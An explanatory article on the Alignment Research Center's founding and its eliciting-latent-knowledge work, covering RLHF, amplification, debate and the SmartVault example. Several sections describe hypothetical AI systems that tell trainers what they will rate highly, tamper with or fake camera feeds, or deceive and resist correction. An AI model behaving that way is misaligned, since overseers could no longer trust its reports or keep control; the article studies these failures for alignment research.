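# The Founding of the Alignment Research Center and Its Work on Eliciting Latent Knowledge

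## What did Paul Christiano work on at OpenAI, and what did it leave unsolved?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. An AI system that predicts the world well may internally represent facts that no person can observe. ELK is the problem of training such a system to answer questions about those facts honestly when nobody can check the answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that the researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021, posed the problem in a report that December. In January and February 2022 ARC offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals.

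The problem grew out of Christiano's earlier work at OpenAI. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went on to do alignment research there (Filan, 2021). His website says he ran the company's language model alignment team. He left in January 2021, and the OpenAI Foundation has since announced that he is joining its board. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues developed several ways of training AI systems on tasks whose goal nobody knows how to write down. All of them rely on human judgement, and by 2020 Christiano had described what he thought human judgement would miss.

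### Training and the alignment problem

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers set the parameters by choosing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs fall short on a set of examples, and using gradient descent to reduce it. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ represents the parameters, L(θ) is the loss, ∇L(θ) contains the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step.

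Training produces a procedure that no one wrote and that people usually find very hard to understand. Gradient descent responds only to the loss, so if two quite different procedures have the same loss on the training examples, the examples don't favour either one. Much of the later argument about ELK depends on this.

The alignment problem arises because developers can seldom measure exactly what they want. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) gave the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and may be a good proxy for the very complicated goal of long-term benefit to society. But an AI system that maximizes the ratings hard enough may maintain fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

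### Learning from human comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy chooses actions and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that lead to high reward more likely. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but scrambling an egg has no score, and it is far from clear how to write one as a function of a robot's sensor readings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) replaced the written reward with people's opinions about which of two attempts looked better. Christiano wrote it with Dario Amodei, also at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind; the remaining author was Tom Brown. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

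1. The policy acts in its environment, and the software cuts the resulting behaviour into clips of one to two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and marks one as better, marks them as equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. A separate network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that account for the person's choices.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can.

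These steps run side by side, so people keep judging the policy's newest behaviour and the reward model keeps changing in response.

The third step needs a rule that links rewards to choices. Write R(A) and R(B) for the total predicted reward over clips A and B. The reward model then puts the probability that a person prefers A at

exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If two clips have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. The team also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.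 They asked people to compare clips rather than score them out of ten because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

Contractors supplied most of the feedback. They read one or two sentences about each task, then typically spent three to five seconds comparing each pair of clips. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train a policy that nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results were weaker on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons each. On Q*bert, the policy never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard algorithm with access to the real score, since people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars.

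Games and robot benchmarks already have a written reward, so they are good for testing the method but give little reason to use it. Backflips are a better example of why the method is useful, because nobody had to define a backflip in code. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to perform a series of backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the authors themselves supplied in less than an hour.

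One failure in the paper matters more here than its successes. When the team gathered all the feedback at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The solution was to keep asking people for feedback during training, which works because anyone watching these rallies can tell that something has gone wrong.

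Researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano, applied RLHF to language models in 2019 and 2020, and it has since become a standard stage in training chat assistants. RLHF requires much less of people than demonstrating a task would, but they still have to be able to recognise good behaviour.

### Iterated amplification

For some tasks, people cannot even judge how well an AI system has performed. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei listed setting economic policy, advancing the frontier of science and managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in enough of the relevant information, and the results can take years to appear. They proposed iterated amplification, which combines smaller judgements that people can make into the judgement they need.

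A human expert receives a question and breaks it into smaller questions, which go to copies of the model being trained. The expert combines the replies into an answer to the original question, and the model learns to give that answer directly, without the intermediate steps. This makes the copies slightly more useful, so the expert can answer slightly harder questions with their help, and the cycle repeats. At first the model answers at random and the expert does all the work; later the expert mostly coordinates. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines replies, and this second model generates most of the training data.

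If the question is which of two public transit designs is better, H might ask which is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Cost divides into construction, maintenance and disruption from building work. Maintenance divides further into categories of expense, and a copy of X can look for comparable projects for each one. Once H has the answers, H still has to decide how to weigh a saving against worse service for some riders. This is a value judgement, and the hope is that X learns it along with the facts. The split need not be efficient, because X can learn from the result as long as H with several copies does a little better than one copy alone.

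The experiments used five puzzles that had little in common with transit planning. One gave X a permutation of 64 items, which is a fixed way of shuffling them, and asked where a given item ends up after k shuffles. The result of a single shuffle can be looked up. To find where an item lands after 16 shuffles, one can ask where it lands after 8, then where the item in that position lands after 8 more. X therefore starts by learning to answer questions about two or three shuffles, which require only look-ups. Once it can handle a given number of shuffles, it can learn to handle about twice as many. Another puzzle asked for the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links.

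On all five puzzles, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Training used the source of the decompositions between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas ordinary training on correct answers used tens of millions of examples. This is a real result, because X was learning from a team made up largely of its own copies, with no outside measure of success, and could easily have been unstable.

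It is much less informative about the transit question. A hand-coded program played the part of H, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments provided no evidence on whether people can break down interesting real-world questions. In the puzzles, the software always correctly answered the questions at the bottom of the tree, such as where one shuffle sends an item. There is no such guarantee for real questions, and if nobody can look up or work out the answer to the last question in the chain, amplification has nothing reliable to build on.

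### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems debate before a human judge. Each system answers the same question, and they then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Asked where to go on holiday, for example, one says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess these points but does not have to think of them. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In an idealised version, where the judge is a computer program limited to quick checks, debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes working out perfect play in many board games. Without a debate, the same judge can settle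 only problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify.

In one experiment, the team had two agents debate which handwritten digit an image showed, while the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Seven years later, the approach was still some way from a finished method. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sketches an argument that training by debate could make an AI research assistant mostly honest, and identifies open research problems that must be solved before the case is compelling. Irving and colleagues had also noted a limit that bears directly on ELK, which is that the debaters must reveal something they cannot fake. However long two agents argue about whether a coin came up heads, the judge learns nothing if no one uncovers the coin.

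### Inaccessible information

The coin example illustrates a general problem that RLHF, amplification and debate share. In RLHF a person judges a clip, in amplification a person judges how to combine smaller answers, and in debate a person judges an argument. These methods extend human judgement, but they fail when the relevant facts can be neither seen nor explained. Christiano's post *Inaccessible Information* (3 June 2020) was the first clear statement of this problem.

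His opening example is a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. Anyone can test the predictions by waiting for her to speak. To make them, the model may have developed a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking, since her thoughts explain her words, but nobody can test that representation. Saying that the model "knows" Alice's thoughts means that its calculations track them and use them to predict her words, not that it can describe them on request.

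Christiano counted information as accessible if people can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable things right would also report it correctly. For instance, a model that learns to forecast the next day might also be able to forecast the next month. All other information is inaccessible. A person can read the figure on a bank statement, but it may not match how much money they really have. They can also see what is on their computer screen and have no way to tell whether an intruder controls the machine.

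Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* restated the problem with an example from astronomy. A civilisation that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions. The network then predicts the planets' positions accurately many days ahead, but the astronomers still do not know the laws of motion, even if something equivalent is at work inside the network.

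Christiano argued that two very different procedures would do well if developers trained a model to answer questions by rewarding correct answers where they can check and asking for consistent, plausible answers elsewhere. One procedure translates the model's representation of Alice's mind into words. The other, which he called the instrumental policy, gives whichever answer it predicts the people doing the training will rate highest. Where people can check, they rate the true answer highest, so the two procedures agree. Where people cannot check, the instrumental policy gives whatever answer they will find most convincing.

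The marks depend only on what the trainers can see. A model that understands its trainers well enough will therefore score no worse by following the instrumental policy, and it may score better, because the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to people. The instrumental policy may also be simpler, since it only has to swap one question for another, whereas honest reporting needs extra machinery to translate an unfamiliar internal representation into human language. Because gradient descent responds only to the loss, developers who train this way may have little control over which policy they get.

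Christiano thought inaccessible facts would matter a great deal. He asked his readers to picture a company that makes decisions entirely by metrics it can easily test. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would run out, and its research would stall, because none of these losses would show up in the tests. People who could question their AI systems only about accessible facts would be in a similar position, and they might have to compete with AI systems that use everything they have learned to pursue some goal of their own. People would be at a disadvantage because they need human flourishing in particular to be accessible before they can aim an AI system at it, while almost any accessible long-term goal would be enough for a dangerous system.

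Christiano doubted that amplification or debate could solve alignment at scale on their own. Much of what a model learns may resemble a person's hunch that one tower of cards will stand longer than another. Such hunches have often been right, but there is little other reason to trust them. They can't be broken into smaller questions, as amplification requires, and a debater who relies on one can offer the judge no argument beyond its track record. Christiano still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available.

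Christiano acknowledged that the argument is informal and that there was a reasonable chance someone could use one of its gaps to find a solution. It shows that the training signal need not favour honesty, but an argument of this kind cannot show how often a real model would learn the instrumental policy.

A month later he thought he might have found a way through. *Learning the prior* (2020), which he posted on 5 July, proposed to have people, and not the network, decide how to extend what the data show to new cases. Take a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A network that trains on them may pick up the rule that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean a husky, and it will then go wrong on a husky in a field. Christiano's alternative was to search for a written guide, Z, that would help people label the photographs. The search looks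 for the Z that maximizes

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the guide on its own. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that someone who assumes the guide is true would assign to the correct label y for photograph x, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. An instruction to look for white pixels fits the data, but people find it absurd, so it scores badly on the first term. A description of a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog scores well on both. People then apply the winning guide to a sample of the new photographs, and a network only has to imitate them on the rest. The idea later became known as imitative generalization.

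A guide to everything an advanced model has learned would be far too long for anyone to read, so Christiano suggested using amplification or debate to let people consult it piece by piece. He was more hopeful than he had been in June, though he thought the approach might still fail for fundamental philosophical reasons. He was less sure in a later exchange in the post's comments. He wrote that if the guide has to hold as much as a neural network does, it will probably have to look a lot like the network's weights, which people cannot read. He wondered whether he had merely reframed the original problem, which was still open when he left OpenAI and founded ARC.

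## How and why was the Alignment Research Center founded?

Christiano spent his first months after OpenAI planning, doing some theoretical research, dealing with logistics and taking time off. He began working at ARC in March 2021, according to his website. On 26 April, he posted *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021) on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. The copy on his own blog is dated 27 April. He described ARC as a new non-profit and said he was its only member at the time.

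ARC would work on intent alignment, which means making AI systems that try to do what their operators want. An intent-aligned system can still make honest mistakes, such as ordering the wrong medicine because it misread a label. A system that orders the right medicine only when someone is watching is not intent aligned. The definition doesn't settle whose wishes should count. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that began on the Forum on 30 April, Christiano said he thought it best to keep alignment techniques separate from decisions about values, and that people found this surprisingly controversial.

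He thought a great deal was at stake. That December he told Filan that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which accounts for the chance that things go well. If he knew people would fail as badly as possible, he would put the loss close to 100%.

He first aimed to build a small team working on theory. He also expected to implement the resulting techniques later, perhaps quite soon, and help AI companies adopt them. He saw a good chance of big improvements within a few years. He explained in the AMA that ARC would look for an algorithm that companies could use straight away and that would also leave them better prepared for more capable systems. ARC would then publish it, talk to people at the companies and offer to help implement it. If the companies were slow to adopt it, anyone who wanted to pressure them would at least have something specific to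 ask for.

### Staff, board and money

Christiano said in the AMA that he hoped to hire about two researchers in 2021 and then, if things went well, to double ARC's size every year or two. By the end of the year he had one hire, Mark Xu. *ARC is hiring!* listed the two of them as ARC's research staff, with an office in Berkeley, California. ARC hoped to add one or two more researchers in early 2022, at salaries between $150,000 and $400,000, and welcomed people with no research background if they were excited about inventing algorithms and finding cases where those algorithms fail.

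*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) appeared under ARC's name, but one of its three authors, Ajeya Cotra, was a collaborator from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, recommended the report on his blog, Cold Takes, in *AI alignment research links*. He described ARC there as "a two-person organization I'm on the board of" and said that he had read such papers partly because of his personal connections.

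Open Philanthropy also funded ARC, recommending a grant of $265,000 for general support, enough to pay one researcher at the top of the advertised salary range for about eight months. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022) dates that grant to March 2022, after the prize contest had closed, and records a second grant of $1.25 million over two years. The people who judged ARC's work worth funding were close to the people who did it. This was common in a field with few researchers and even fewer funders, but it makes the grants weak evidence of what outsiders thought of the work.

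### Why begin with theory?

Christiano had trained in theory, and he returned to it at ARC. He explained why in *My research methodology* (2021). Most ideas for making AI safe depend on facts about neural networks that nobody yet knows, such as what they learn and how they change as they grow. Christiano wanted an algorithm that would avoid the worst failures whatever those facts turned out to be. In such a failure, an AI system would strategically deceive him and resist his attempts to correct it. He would also reject an algorithm that made the system uncompetitive with an ordinary one.

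He thought the higher bar would speed up the work, even though it made a hard problem harder. Under his standard, a researcher can reject an algorithm by thinking of a plausible situation in which it fails. This can be done with pen and paper in an afternoon, whereas finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice requires building it. The results should also last longer, because they don't rest on guesses about what future systems will look like.

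Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He admitted that the upper figure came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One of his arguments was that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't, so even failure could reveal which situations make alignment hard. But problems in those fields are usually stated exactly, and he conceded that his was not. People could dispute what counts as a plausible story. In the AMA he guessed that most people around him didn't expect him to succeed, though they were glad for him to try.

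Paul Christiano did not think theory could replace experiments, and he wanted both to go on in parallel. He gave a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that empirical work was all that mattered. Even if he found a very good algorithm on paper, he expected the practical work that followed to require far more resources than the theory.

The older Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also did theoretical work on alignment, and a reader of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) job notice asked how the two differed. ARC replied that it worked on systems trained with something like modern machine learning and took an "algorithm-first" approach, whereas MIRI's was "understanding-first". ARC thought most MIRI researchers considered ARC's goal out of reach without some philosophical breakthrough, while its own estimate was around 50-50.

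### Where amplification stopped

By the time he announced ARC, Christiano already had a failure story for each of the main methods he had worked on. The one about amplification, in *My research methodology*, makes his earlier worry about inaccessible information more concrete. In this story, an AI system learns from a great deal of video how the physical world works, using gradient descent to search a vast number of possible models. The resulting model predicts what cameras will show and also tracks things no camera sees, such as what code a computer is running.

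Amplification, which divides a question into smaller ones, can't divide up this search. The search takes far more computation than the trained system can do while answering a question, and it produces too many intermediate results to store. Developers who refuse to use the resulting model will fall behind those who use it. But if they use it, the system may choose a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras and make them show convincing false images. The assistants have no access to the off-camera facts that would expose the plan.

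The fiction in this story can get past careful people with helpful assistants, even when amplification works as intended. Christiano came to think that the worst obstacles to both amplification and debate would likewise remain even if the methods worked as hoped. This was his main reason for changing direction, since refining how assistants help a judge would not remove an obstacle that even perfect assistants would face.

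Imitative generalization, the search for a written guide that helps people predict the data, was meant to avoid this problem. In his failure story, the best guide describes the world atom by atom, and the data can be worked out directly from the atoms. Adding a chapter on how atoms make up people and diamonds would then improve no prediction. It would make the guide longer and therefore less probable, so the search would leave it out. People could use the resulting guide to predict every pixel but would learn nothing they care about from it.

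On closer examination, Christiano found that this story contradicts itself, because a computer cannot simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer. But the same difficulty arises if the guide is merely written in unfamiliar concepts that are simpler than human ones, and he concluded that this could probably happen.

### The naive strategy

Christiano had a failure story for each of these methods, so he turned to a much simpler method that he had long avoided. His *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that learns both to make money and to answer questions about the world. Developers train it to answer questions using only those that people can answer reliably, and hope that it will be equally honest about the rest. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should tell them about the merger, and if it expects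 the merger because executives have been in talks for a month, it should tell them about the talks.

He had avoided this strategy largely because he feared it would produce the instrumental policy, which tells the trainers whatever they will rate highly. He now returned to it for two reasons. First, he had come to think that imitative generalization would sometimes need a neural network to translate what a model has worked out into human language and back, and training such a translator raises many of the same difficulties. Second, he noticed that a large share of the machine learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment were counting on some version of the naive strategy, so if it had an unfixable flaw, their optimism was unfounded.

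The change had already begun by April. When someone in the AMA asked what had recently changed his mind, he said that models telling people what they want to hear now seemed a larger part of the long-term problem than he had thought.

### An attempt at a repair

Christiano had published a fix shortly before he published his description of the problem. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) describes a model that watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. If an honest model can foresee that someone will blackmail Alice, it will say so when asked. The instrumental model instead gives the answer it predicts the people who label the data would give, and they may never find out about the blackmail.

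Christiano then used illustrative figures to explain his earlier suspicion that the instrumental model is simpler. He assumed that training tends to find the shortest description that fits the data, with each extra bit halving a model's chance of being found. Both models need the same picture of the world, which takes N bits, say a trillion. That picture already includes people, so the instrumental model needs only another 1,000 bits to point to the answers they would give. The honest model needs perhaps 10,000 bits to specify how its picture translates into English, so its description is 9,000 bits longer and training is far less likely to find it.

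Christiano's idea was to make the translation pay for itself. The network gets two output sections, or heads. One gives the honest answer and the other predicts the human answer, and together they cost 11,000 bits. Training first settles both heads and half of the picture of the world, leaving out how people behave. It then fills in the other half under one condition, which is that the two heads agree on every question in a carefully checked set. Almost any randomly chosen description of human behaviour would have people using words wrongly, so the condition rules out nearly all of them. If about one in 2^10,000 survives, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

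(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

This only ties with the instrumental model. To break the tie, he proposed labelling some of the data much more carefully, using extra cameras, several people's answers and help from other AI systems. The careful labels would correct mistakes in the ordinary ones, so a model that predicted the ordinary answers would no longer fit. Predicting the careful labels might take 2,000 bits, which would put the honest model 1,000 bits ahead. Finally, he proposed judging answers only where people were confident which of two was better, to avoid penalising an honest answer that looked wrong.

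Christiano called the assumptions behind these figures "somewhat-heroic" and doubted that many of the details would last. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that grew out of work with Christiano, soon identified numerous problems with the proposal and could fix only some of them. Christiano had been trying to solve two problems. Labelling mistakes reward the instrumental policy, and a model that already predicts people can easily reuse that ability. In his post on the naive strategy, he wrote that he didn't think he had succeeded, although he still expected some approach to deal with both problems.

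### Two pictures of the world

He soon found a case that the repair did not seem to cover. Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021) drops the assumption that the AI system already has another reason to predict people, and supposes only that the system and its trainers divide up the world differently. For instance, a person sees solid objects and trees, while the system tracks small moving parts and sorts plants by its own scheme.

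Let ω be a video and q a question about it. A person who watches the video forms beliefs P(s | ω) about the state of the world, s, and answers from those beliefs. The AI system forms its own beliefs, P′(s′ | ω), about states s′ described in its own terms. To answer honestly it needs a translation, c, from its states into human ones. The two ways of answering are then

human answer = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

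honest answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω))).

Only the honest answer uses c. Suppose someone has hacked a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. The system's state includes the hack, and c should translate this as "the camera is showing a fake". A system that answers as a human would instead works out what the video will look like and what a person would believe after watching it, then reports a cat. The two answers agree when nobody has tampered with the video.

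The human answer could well be the simpler one to learn. It requires a description of how people picture the world, but if people arrived at that picture by looking for simple explanations that predict well, the description may be about as short as it can be. Christiano saw no comparable reason for c to be short. His earlier repair relied on the honest translation making up for the complexity it added, and here it might not. He described the argument as shaky and recommended testing it on specific examples.

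He also asked whether an honest translation would be good enough. If the system's plan involves tiny machines for which people have no concept, c will leave them out, and people may believe they are in control when they aren't. He had expected this to be a severe problem but tentatively decided that it wasn't, because events that people can't understand matter only if they have consequences that people can understand. For example, if the machines were slowly biasing human decisions, people could understand the bias without understanding the machines.

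One of his ideas for finding c was that small changes to a situation should have small effects on its translation. If the hack went slightly wrong, a person would notice a glitch and realise that the picture was false. So if a system answers as a person would, a tiny change can switch its answer from "there is a cat" to "the camera is showing a fake", whereas the right translation would be "fake" both times. He could not turn this into a method because he didn't know how to define a small change in the system's own terms without relying on the human picture of the situation.

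This mismatch became the centre of ARC's work. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, written after a week of work with Christiano on the problem, now opens with a note that the ELK report has made it obsolete. In the report, Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers had pointed to similar problems over the previous decade, and said they were adding a more precise account of the difficulty and possible ways to address it. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to solving the problem or understand much better why it is so difficult.

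## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

Christiano and colleagues published the ELK report on 14 December 2021 and announced it in a short Alignment Research Center post, *ARC's first technical report*. They use the example of an imaginary vault that holds a diamond to examine the mismatch between an AI system's picture of the world and a human's.

### The vault

The vault, called the SmartVault, is a building full of sensors and actuators, which are devices that lock, move or switch things. In the right combinations, the actuators can stop even sophisticated robberies. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the actuators, so they leave that to an AI system.

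The system is built around the predictor, a model that is given the camera's video so far and a sequence of actions the vault could take, and learns to predict the video that would follow. The system then chooses what to do in four steps.

1. A search procedure proposes many sequences of actions.
2. The predictor produces a video for each one.
3. A further model, trained on people's judgements of such videos, estimates how good each video would look to a person.
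4. The vault carries out the sequence with the best estimate.

People can follow some of these sequences, but many are far too complicated. They can still judge the results, so the system can usefully find defences that no person would have thought of. Relying on results also makes the system dangerous, because one sequence may stop the robber while another lets the robber leave with the diamond and alters the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond on a pedestal. If the two videos match, people will give them the same rating.

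In Astral Codex Ten's plain-language retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. A system that could easily have stopped the theft may learn to help with it, because its training rewards pictures of a safe diamond. A more thorough search for the safest-looking future can make this worse. Christiano had pointed out in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* that corrupted sensors can show more security than any real vault could achieve, so such a search may predictably end in tampering.

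### What the predictor must have worked out

Suppose that one plan switches the camera feed to an old recording at two in the morning, just before the robber comes in. A predictor that failed to represent the switch would wrongly forecast a video of the robber crossing the floor. If it correctly forecasts a video of an undisturbed diamond, something in its calculations must reflect the switch.

Christiano and colleagues think the predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense. The knowledge is latent because it shapes the video without appearing in it. Anyone can understand that a camera isn't showing the room, and the owners wouldn't have to understand how the tampering works. If they could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan.

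### Why not add more cameras?

The owners could install cameras that watch one another, tell the raters to pay closer attention, or send a guard to look. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are sensible, but they don't want safety to depend on them. Sensors that defeat one system's plans may not defeat a more capable system's, and nobody can be sure in advance how capable a system must be to get around them. The guard is a sensor too, and in the worst case the vault incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report. Christiano and colleagues also think the arrangement is unstable if people must keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

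Christiano had already asked whether AI helpers could build better sensors as fast as other systems learned to fool them, and he wasn't sure. Even a very capable helper might do little more than build smaller and smaller cameras. If it built instruments out of tiny machines that people don't understand, they would have to ask it what the readings meant, and would again need an honest answer they couldn't check. He also found it strange to build physical instruments to get information that a model already had.

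Developers could instead refuse to build systems that pick plans people can't understand, but others might build them anyway if they worked well. Christiano and colleagues want to keep the powerful search and remove its incentive to fool people.

### The reporter and the first strategy

In the simplest picture, the predictor first infers what is happening and then turns this into a video, though real networks may not divide so neatly into two stages. The reporter is a second output section attached after the first stage, so it can use what the predictor has inferred. It takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer.

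The developers can't train the reporter directly on cases of undetectable tampering, because they don't know the right answers. Their first strategy is Christiano's naive one, which is to train only on questions people can answer. For the vault, they let a weak AI system operate the actuators. Its plans are simple enough for people to follow from the video and the list of actions. It may try to tamper with the camera, but only in ways obvious to the people watching. Those people write down the correct answers, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter until its answers match.

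There is some reason to expect honesty to carry over to the harder questions. The predictor has already done the hard part, so the most natural way to answer may be to put its conclusions into words. Honesty could also fail to carry over in silly ways. For example, a reporter could answer correctly in every year except 2022, when it answers "banana" to everything. Christiano and colleagues ignore such failures because they expect ordinary techniques that favour simple models to prevent them. They worry instead about a reporter that consistently follows a single sensible but wrong rule.

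### Bayes nets

To describe that reporter, they need an assumption about how the predictor works internally, so they suppose it uses a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of any full set of values, one for each variable.

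A very small net for the vault might have three variables: S, whether a thief has the diamond; H, whether someone has hacked the camera; and V, whether the video shows a diamond. Arrows run from S and H to V, so

P(S, H, V) = P(S) × P(H) × P(V | S, H).

Take some made-up figures for what a person believes. There is a 10% chance of theft and, independently, a 0.1% chance of a hacked camera. A working camera shows the truth, and a hacked one always shows a diamond. The person then watches a video in which the diamond is on its pedestal. The probability that it has gone is

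(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00011,

or about 1 in 9,000. The top line is the chance of a theft behind a hacked camera, and the bottom line adds the chance that there was no theft at all. This person has reasoned perfectly well and is almost certain that the diamond is safe.

Working backwards in this way from an observation to its causes is called inference. With three variables, it takes one line. In a large net, running events forwards is easy, since you choose a value for each variable in turn, but working backwards can be extremely hard because you have to find the explanations that fit the observation.

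The predictor has its own net, with different variables. They might range from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. The predictor takes the first part of the video and the sequence of actions as given, calculates probabilities for everything else, and uses them to predict the rest of the video. If the actions would hack the camera, it assigns a hack a probability close to 1. The person has the same list of actions but can't tell what they would do, so still puts the probability of a hack at one in a thousand.

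Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a real network is unlikely to be one tidy Bayes net. They argue that a predictor could still reason this way about at least part of the world, so a strategy meant to work for any predictor must work for this one. They also doubt that it would be easier to get honest answers from a messier predictor, though a method might not fail until the network was larger. In their deliberately simplified example, a method that works for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work for messy networks of up to a trillion, because most of those parameters would not belong to a single model of the world.

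### Two ways to answer

The person and the predictor may represent the diamond's location differently. Suppose the person has one variable for where the diamond is, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has a variable for each position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position, and no variable for the diamond itself.

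Translating the predictor's positions into the person's descriptions is simple here, because it only requires finding the position that holds the diamond and checking which description covers it. Suppose the vault extends 10 metres from a corner in each direction and the pedestal stands at (5, 5, 1). If the predictor has the diamond at (5, 5, 1), the person's variable should be "inside the SmartVault". If it has the diamond at (40, 12, 1), surrounded by the fabric of a bag, the variable should be "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator is a reporter that fills in all of the person's variables this way and then answers from them.

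A reporter could also fill them in by ignoring the positions and taking only the video so far, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It would then work out what a person would conclude from these, as in the calculation that gave 1 in 9,000. This reporter is called the human simulator, and it differs from the direct translator in that it fills in what a person would believe rather than what they should believe.

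Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | Position of the diamond in the predictor | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond or the camera | (5, 5, 1) | A diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | (40, 12, 1) | A photograph with its edges showing | No | No |
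| A robber takes the diamond and replaces the camera feed flawlessly | (40, 12, 1) | A diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also compares the untouched vault with the flawless tampering. The two videos are identical, and only the predictor's state differs. The owners would gain nothing by using the human simulator's answers to choose between plans, because the search would still favour any tampering good enough to fool them.

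Christiano and colleagues also give an exact version of the problem, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The imaginary people there see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain changes in terms of objects, such as one that travels diagonally. The predictor tracks every individual cell and assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid. Someone asks how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time.

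The direct translator needs the pattern of cells that makes up the object, and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which this pattern appears there. The human simulator doesn't use the pattern. For each history, it calculates the block counts and what people would infer from them, then averages the results. A programmer could write down either procedure in full.

Outside such examples, the authors can't say precisely what makes a translation correct, or even why one should exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so it should be possible to go from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's. They think a better philosophical account of this might help solve ELK. For the counterexamples, they only need cases where nobody doubts the right answer, such as a missing diamond.

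### Why both reporters get the same marks

The training data contain untouched vaults and clumsy tampering, but no flawless tampering, or at least none with a correct label, since the labelers would not have noticed it. So in every training example, what a person would believe is true. The direct translator and the human simulator both match every label, so each has a loss of zero, and gradient descent could produce either. Christiano and colleagues say they have no argument that it won't produce the human simulator, which is enough reason for them to look for something better, though they don't claim that it will.

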